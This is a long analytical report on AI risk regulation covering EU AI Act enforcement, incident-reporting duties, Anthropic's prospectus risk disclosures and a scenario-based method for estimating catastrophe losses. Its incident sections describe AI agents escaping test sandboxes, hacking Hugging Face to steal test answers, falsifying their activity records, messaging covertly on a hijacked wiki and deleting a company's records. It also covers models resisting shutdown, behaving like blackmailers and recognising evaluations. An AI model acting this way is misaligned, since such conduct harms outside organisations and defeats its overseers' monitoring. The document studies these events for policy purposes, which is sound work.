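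The Code has since made capability tiers the standard method for its signatories, who may add risk estimates to a tier but do not have to. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable probability for any systemic risk, although Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one. The arrangement resembles the new American rules for advanced reactors, under which each applicant proposes its own safety targets. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve those targets before it grants a license, whereas an AI developer in Europe can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

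### What "probability" can mean

The Code still requires an estimate of probability, and its drafters wanted companies to interpret systemic risk in light of the Act's general definition of risk. That definition leaves much unspecified, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall found in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (August 2026) that the Commission had not presented a specific method for calculating risk. They wrote about AI systems such as hiring tools, not about systemic risk, but the problems they describe apply to both.

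One problem is deciding which event the probability refers to. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm, and people have 100 million conversations with it a year. Serious harm is then almost certain to occur at least once during the year. A company could truthfully report either the probability per conversation or the probability per year.

Another choice is how to estimate the risk of a harm that has never happened. If a company counts only past cases, its estimate is zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to collect little data, and call such choices "risk hacking". Some statisticians would instead start from a prior estimate, which is above zero even if nobody has seen the harm.

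A company can also choose between the upper and lower ends of its range of uncertainty. In the earlier example, a model refuses to help with a weapon in all 3,000 tests. The upper bound on its failure rate, with about 95% confidence, is 1 in 1,000, and the lower bound is zero. If the law allowed a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the model would pass on the lower bound and fail on the upper one.

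The choice also changes the incentive to test. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound would be 1 in 100 and the lower bound zero. A company judged by the upper bound would need about 30,000 clean tests to meet the limit, so it would have a good reason to keep testing, while one judged by the lower bound could stop almost at once. Regulators who worry about catastrophes should prefer the upper bound, although it will delay some harmless models. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations rather than choosing one for every case.

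Gasiola and colleagues also consider how to combine probability with severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which can make an extreme but very unlikely risk look trivial. They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider first how bad the harm could be and then how probable it is. Their examples include the ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which applies, with exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case.

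The rules on systemic risk fit this reading fairly well. Capability is a rough proxy for how much damage a model could do, and the developer considers probability only after the model is in the category. The duty to investigate therefore applies even when nobody knows the probability.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026, but not the rules on general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking them since August 2, 2026, as planned. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments that took effect on July 27 delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in recruitment and medical devices. Those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

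The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the safety questions went to about 10 companies and the copyright questions to about 20, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

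In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December, publicly reported enforcement of the systemic-risk rules had not gone beyond such requests. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

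Four months is a short time to investigate companies of this size, and requests for information are a reasonable start, but the companies themselves supply the information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power, and to move on to evaluations, fines and market removals where necessary.

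The Office may not have enough expertise to check those claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen has said that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them well requires a high level of expertise and enough time. When the Commission sent companies its requests for information, it included guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models.

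## Whether the 2026 AI security incidents had to be reported

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems, often while their developers were testing how well the models could hack. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, and no reported damage came near the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But the models attacked real systems without being told to, and one developer took seven months to notice.

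In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring reports in January 2026, so the 2026 security incidents were an early test of both its law and the EU's.

### What the models did

The best-known case began with an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reports. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI knew that its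 models were responsible, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent in August. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days later.

Other OpenAI cases came to light afterwards. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. In June, its agents broke into an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses both cases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts.

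Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth by September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

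Google has revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during testing, according to a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website. CNN reported a similar incident involving Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

### The legal triggers

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

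- someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights (its internal values) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

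A foreign government could therefore steal a model's weights without triggering the duty to report, as long as the theft injured nobody. Only the clause on deception can apply before any harm occurs, and a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) omits that clause.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will allow 72 hours to report an incident that meets the definition, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

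The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. EU legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as hiring tools, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so most hacking would not count as harm to property.

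The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. It gives companies five days to report such a breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The guidelines and the Code do not bind courts.

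Lawyers also disagree about how far the EU duty covers models that are still in development or used only internally, and so are not on the EU market.

### Applying the triggers to the incidents

In California, the duty to report depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the Hugging Face attack soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but nobody outside the company then knew whether the models had hidden what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad when it says the law excludes this kind of test.

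Arnold and Llerena had the most difficulty with the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less harm than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires. Since then, the Institute has reported that some agents falsified the records of their own activity. This makes deception easier to show, but not whether the risk of a catastrophe increased. To determine that, a developer has to compare the risk before and after the incident, and nobody can measure either.

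California officials took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

| Incident | California's deception clause (New York and Illinois from 2027) | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Disputed: some agents falsified records, but increased catastrophic risk is hard to show | Disputed: no physical damage, and the main model was never on the market |
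| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Probably not: no clear deception of OpenAI | Disputed: the models attacked others, and no physical damage is known |
| Australian health portal (OpenAI) | Probably not, for the same reason | Disputed, for the same reason |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Disputed: the agents communicated covertly, but did little that points to a catastrophe | Disputed: no demonstrated harm |
| Four incidents (Anthropic) | Probably not: Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Disputed: no physical damage, and the tests were of a kind it runs before release |
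| Three companies (Google) and one (Meta) | Unclear: depends on whether the models deceived their developers | Disputed: no physical damage is known, and the models may not have been on the market |

California's rule also covers only frontier models, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack is one. Developers can choose whether to report incidents involving smaller models.

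In Europe, the Hugging Face case is complicated because OpenAI was using two kinds of model. It never intended to release the internal one. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, because a model need only have contributed indirectly, and that a report leaving out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. This argument seems right, but it would not cover an attack by internal models alone.

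### What the companies reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It filed nothing about RubyGems, according to the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the Office about the Australian breach. It filed a report on the German wiki, but the Commission won't say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that outside researchers found the agents' messages on the wiki and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had covered it. The company's leaders had known for weeks. The researchers could have filed a report through California's Cal OES portal, which is open to anyone, but the Office must review only developers' reports and may ignore those from the public.

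Companies also decide how much outsiders can check. OpenAI gave a group of investigators six days of supervised access to its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to a letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office. They could see only records from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using message boards since May. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wider access for at least eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

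In mid-September OpenAI published six reports on other "concerning" incidents, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also said OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of the others.

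### The case for a broader duty

The Institute for Law & AI wants European regulators to interpret "serious incident" according to the purpose of reporting, which is to tell the AI Office about dangers that only the companies can see. It points out that the Commission's guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example of a cybersecurity breach. A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems carries out the breach itself, so the rule can't be limited to attacks on models. The Code also lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that developers must address.

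This is a good reading of the guidelines, but a company fined for following the Act's narrower wording might reasonably object. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems suggests that companies won't adopt the broad reading voluntarily. The Institute accepts that the law is uncertain and asks the AI Office to clarify it, including for near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk.

It proposes changing California's statute so that developers would have to report whenever someone accesses unreleased weights without permission, a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, or critical infrastructure is damaged. They would have to report these events even if nobody was injured. Developers can observe such events without judging whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident report is supposed to produce the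 information needed for that judgment.

The Institute would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Under the present law, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them. Anthropic's January incident shows how long discovery can take even when a company has been looking.

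California also can't pass a report on to other developers that have the same weakness. OpenAI and Google both had incidents in May. If they had reported the incidents immediately and the state had warned other developers, some of those developers might have checked their test environments before July.

California may soon change its law. Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asked for a definition that covers loss of control. The resulting recommendations would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In late November, Newsom said he had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

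OpenAI also supports a change that would have developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the German wiki incident, where the agents stole nothing.

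### Too many reports for a small office

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than a small office can handle. A commentary on the Institute's website cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something problematic. If companies had to report 30,000 incidents a year and an official spent two hours on each, the work would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 people working full-time. The AI Office's whole evaluation unit had 36 staff in August. Companies could also bury a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones. Singer and colleagues say California has to decide early how to sort incoming reports. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argues for keeping California's law narrow.

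The strength of this objection depends on what companies have to report. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity, so a duty to report every break-in would produce few reports, at least for now. The Institute also proposes that developers report near misses and anything else they think bears materially on public safety, public health or national security, which is more likely to cause a flood of reports.

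To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a simple notice while they deal with an incident and a full report later, and combine less urgent cases in periodic, anonymized summaries. A sensible rule would require immediate notice of every break-in and a quarterly count of everything else. The count should include how many transcripts the company searched, since the number of incidents means little without it.

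### Near misses and the odds of a catastrophe

No AI catastrophe of the kind these laws define has happened, so near misses are the closest thing regulators can count. Aviation authorities likewise investigate when two planes come too close, even if they don't collide. The Institute notes that aviation shields people from sanctions when they report such events, and suggests a similar safe harbor for AI companies. It would need limits, because a company that ran a reckless test should not escape the consequences by reporting what happened. The EU offers weaker protection. Reporting an incident there is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

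Near misses are most useful for showing how safeguards fail. In a reactor risk assessment, they would help fill in the early branches of the event tree. They can also reveal common-cause failures, such as the loss of the two emergency pumps that share a switchboard. Anthropic's four incidents all involved the same partner's exercises and the same kind of mistake, so they are not four independent failures.

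Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the model and the monitor, as if they were independent safeguards, would underestimate the chance that both fail.

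Calculating a rate from near misses is much harder. In July, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth and widened the search. It first scanned everything for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the transcripts that the scan flagged.

| What counts as an opportunity | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the July search | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
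| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is about 2,600 times smaller than the highest, although Claude had not become any safer between the searches. Most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A company that wanted to look safe could truthfully report the lowest rate. The number of incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a rise in reports may only reflect better monitoring.

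To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst needs both a reliable rate of near misses and the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If all 80 incidents in Bonta's count were similar and independent, and none became a catastrophe, the arithmetic used for the 3,000 clean tests would rule out a chance above about 1 in 27 per incident with 95% confidence. These results would be consistent with a chance of 1 in 27, which would mean an average of about three catastrophes in the next 80 incidents, and with a chance of 1 in 1 million, which would almost certainly mean none.

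The incidents also were not all similar. A model stealing test answers is evidence about containment and monitoring, but it provides very little evidence about whether another model could help someone release an engineered virus. To track that danger, developers would need to report different near misses, such as a user getting past the safeguards and obtaining expert-level help with a weapon, even if the user never built it.

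## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus and its warning of existential risk

AI developers send California confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. But a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its risks in a public prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, and published its prospectus on October 26. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

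### The duty to describe risks

The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must explain how each factor affects it or its shares, but doesn't have to estimate how likely any of them is. The SEC discourages companies from listing generic risks that could apply to any business. If the risk discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

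Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing misstates a material fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. If a listed danger later lowers the share price, the company can answer that it warned buyers. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It excluded initial public offerings, but judges often protect companies in those offerings under an older doctrine if specific warnings accompanied the forecast.

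A warning protects a company less if what it warns of has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over that warning because it presented the misuse as hypothetical. Anthropic was more careful. It described bad behavior it had seen in its own tests and cited the year's security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

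### Probability and magnitude in *Basic v. Levinson*

A fact is material if it would matter enough to a reasonable investor to require disclosure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the leading case on uncertain events, a supplier to the steel industry had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold too early sued. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to fix a stage at which merger talks become material. It told courts to balance the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company.

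Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and a merger would add $500 million. If the deal has a 10% chance of happening, the talks are worth $50 million to shareholders, or 5% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know about them. Courts apply no fixed percentage, but this example uses 5% because accountants often use it as a rough first test.

Shareholders in an AI company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than they invested, so the largest loss that can enter the calculation is $1 trillion, whatever happens to the world's eight billion people.

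| Chance of human extinction | Shareholders' expected loss | Share of the company's value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $250 billion | 25% | 2 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | 10% | 800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

Under a 5% threshold, the risk is material only if the odds are at least 1 in 20. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which would make the risk plainly material. An expert who put the odds at 1 in 10,000 would consider the risk trivial to shareholders, even though the expected death toll would be 800,000. If a judge counted the loss to everyone, using Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the end of the world, the expected loss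 would reach the same $50 billion threshold at odds of about 1 in 12,000.

Extinction is also an unusual investment risk because people cannot avoid it by refusing to buy the shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the filing on the blog thezvi, notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds perform identically. On a strictly financial view, the danger gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other. Before the filing came out, The State of AI suggested that competent lawyers could defend calling a warning of extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error.

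The test works better for a catastrophe that would ruin the company but not the stock market. Suppose an attack using AI does $10 trillion of damage, and courts hold the trillion-dollar company liable. Its shareholders lose everything, and at least $9 trillion of the damage still falls on others. Insurers probably couldn't cover that damage either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

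### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to them, or 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Length is a poor measure of candor, though, because many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems such as losing key staff, relying on a few large customers, or facing local opposition to data centers. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

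In the best-known sentence of the filing, Anthropic reports a concern about existential risk among people "both within our organization" and outside it, including researchers and regulators. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. The concern is that AI could pose this risk without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize AI systems, or if the systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also told investors that there can be "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce such risks will succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

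Other passages are more specific. The prospectus says that Anthropic's models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had behaved in ways "resembling blackmail", and that the company's most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. Models also write a large and growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Reactor engineers would call this a possible common-cause failure. Nolan reports that Anthropic also admits that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

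In the September draft, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may notice when it is evaluating them. It called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A year earlier, evaluators had seen signs of the problem in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Fortune (2025) reported.

How much this matters depends on how often models recognize a test without showing it. In the earlier example, 3,000 tests without a failure ruled out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If evaluators discard the 13% in which the model seemed to recognize a test, 2,610 remain, and the limit rises only to about 1 in 870. But they can discard only the tests in which the model showed signs of recognition. If it recognized all 3,000 and behaved well for that reason, the results set no useful limit on how often it would fail in real use.

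Anthropic gave investors no probability of a catastrophe. Its lawyers had good reason to leave one out, since experts can't agree on a number and buyers could challenge any that lacked a reasonable basis. Amodei's estimate was already public, so a court would probably not find that omitting it misled anyone. His estimate also isn't very precise, because the 25% he gave in September 2025 was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean destabilized societies as well as threats to human existence, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

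The missing figure for safety spending is harder to excuse. Hindustan Times reports that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but did not include an amount. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. A company can count what it spent last year without forecasting anything, and investors could compare the total with its rivals' spending.

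### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Securities law protects people as investors, and Anthropic mostly described harms by their effect on the company. For example, if its models develop faster than its safeguards, the resulting incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation "could adversely affect our business", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also listed accidents at other AI companies, because a public backlash could hurt the whole industry. The State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as liability, regulation and lost reputation. It was largely right, although the prospectus kept its plain reference to humanity.

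Chakravorti (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that this leaves out most of the people who would bear the harm. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover matters such as who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects.

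Chakravorti has also built a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include a Polish doctor who became less skilled by relying on an algorithm, and a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged. A statement modeled on the register would be most useful for harms that have already happened to someone. Anthropic would still have to write scenarios for an unprecedented catastrophe, and the proposal includes no method for writing them.

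The warning gives shareholders little power over the danger. Ordinary shares carry at most 49.9% of the votes because a single share controlled by the seven founders always has 50.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, but the public has no vote in that. Investors alarmed by the risks can sell their shares or refuse to buy any, but this doesn't make the models safer unless so many do so that Anthropic struggles to raise money.

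Like a court reviewing an environmental impact statement, the SEC can demand fuller disclosure, but it can't block a share sale because the company's product is dangerous. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the SEC to protect investors, arguing that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become tied to public markets. Anthropic went ahead on November 19. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, Direct Message News reports.

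### Whether risk factors inform investors

The SEC extended the requirement to disclose risk factors to annual reports in 2005, which gave researchers thousands of companies to compare. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that share prices reflected the information. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) found that trading and price swings increased when companies lengthened their risk disclosures. The link was weaker for changes specific to one company than for changes across its industry, which gives some support to critics who call these sections boilerplate.

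Detail seems to make risk warnings more useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu found that markets reacted more strongly to risk factors that gave specifics such as names, dates and amounts. Anthropic's sentence on existential risk is weak by that standard because it gives no date, amount or probability. The passages on shutdown and concealment are better because they describe things that models have done.

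Investors may also overlook changes in what companies disclose. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports from one year to the next. Companies that changed their wording went on to do worse on the stock market than those that kept it, and changes to risk factors were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared the texts. Anthropic's future annual reports will allow the same comparison, and a change to its admission that it may become worse at measuring alignment could reveal more than the 93 pages.

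These studies can't show whether investors price the risk of extinction sensibly, because researchers check disclosures against later events such as losses and bankruptcies. The successful sale doesn't show that buyers ignored the warning either, which Amodei and others had given publicly since at least 2023. But the market has reacted to the prospect of caution. After Amodei called in September for slower AI development, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days, as traders worried that companies would buy fewer chips.

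### Candor or understatement

Nolan calls the filing perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Reuters reported that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, credited the law for the disclosures and praised American markets for making companies set out their risks clearly.

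Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. It mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as routine engineering. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accuses Anthropic of warning about catastrophe in public while racing toward self-improving AI in private.

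The two readings are based on different standards. Anthropic was unusually frank for a company selling shares, but much less frank than its own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Somebody who read only the prospectus could not tell whether the company thought the odds were 1 in 10 or 1 in 1 million. An investor would need to know this to decide whether the risk is material under *Basic*.

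Other AI companies may copy the warning's wording when they list their own shares. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, treats Anthropic's filing as a precursor to theirs. Standard wording would protect each company that used it but would no longer help investors tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

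## A proposal to estimate AI losses from written scenarios

Anthropic warned investors of a catastrophe in its prospectus but didn't say how likely one was. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that regulators could get usable risk estimates for the most capable AI without waiting for data from a disaster. One group would write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Another would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost, as underwriters do to set insurance premiums.

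### Missing probabilities and missing events

Nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is or list all the catastrophes that might happen. Carpenter and colleagues consider the missing list the deeper problem, because estimating a probability requires first identifying the event. Drug regulators who worry that a new pill will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so they only have to find out how often the pill causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that make this possible.

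Without a list, people tend to assume that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem. British planners made a version of this mistake before 2020. They prepared for another influenza pandemic, but the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

### From a story to a number

The proposal builds on an exercise the U.S. Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one request, Treasury asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. Treasury specified the explosive, the amount of radioactive cesium in the car, and a light wind that carried the cesium about 10 kilometers northeast. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers could look up which buildings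 and workers they insured in the area.

Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a routine with six steps.

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a scenario as a chain of events, including what each person and AI system does.
2. Underwriters estimate the probability of the scenario over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those.
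4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new estimates.
6. It writes another scenario and repeats the process.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. Even if nobody trusts the probability, the scenario is useful because it shows where someone could have prevented the attack. If the developer had been watching for such requests, security agencies could have checked the laboratories where the terrorist might make the nerve agent.

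The Treasury exercise is a weaker precedent than it appears because it mainly covers the size of losses. Engineering and accounting are enough to estimate the damage from a given bomb. It is much harder to estimate how often someone will set one off, and the exercise provides no evidence that underwriters can do it.

### The model and a worked example

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". For any one kind of catastrophe, they write the running total of gains and losses up to time *t* as:

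*X*(*t*) = *αt* + *σw*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ)

- *α* is a steady yearly trend.
- *w*(*t*) is a random fluctuation that averages zero, and *σ* sets its size.
- *n* is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, which arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per year.
- *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the losses from each catastrophe, and *ξ* is their average.

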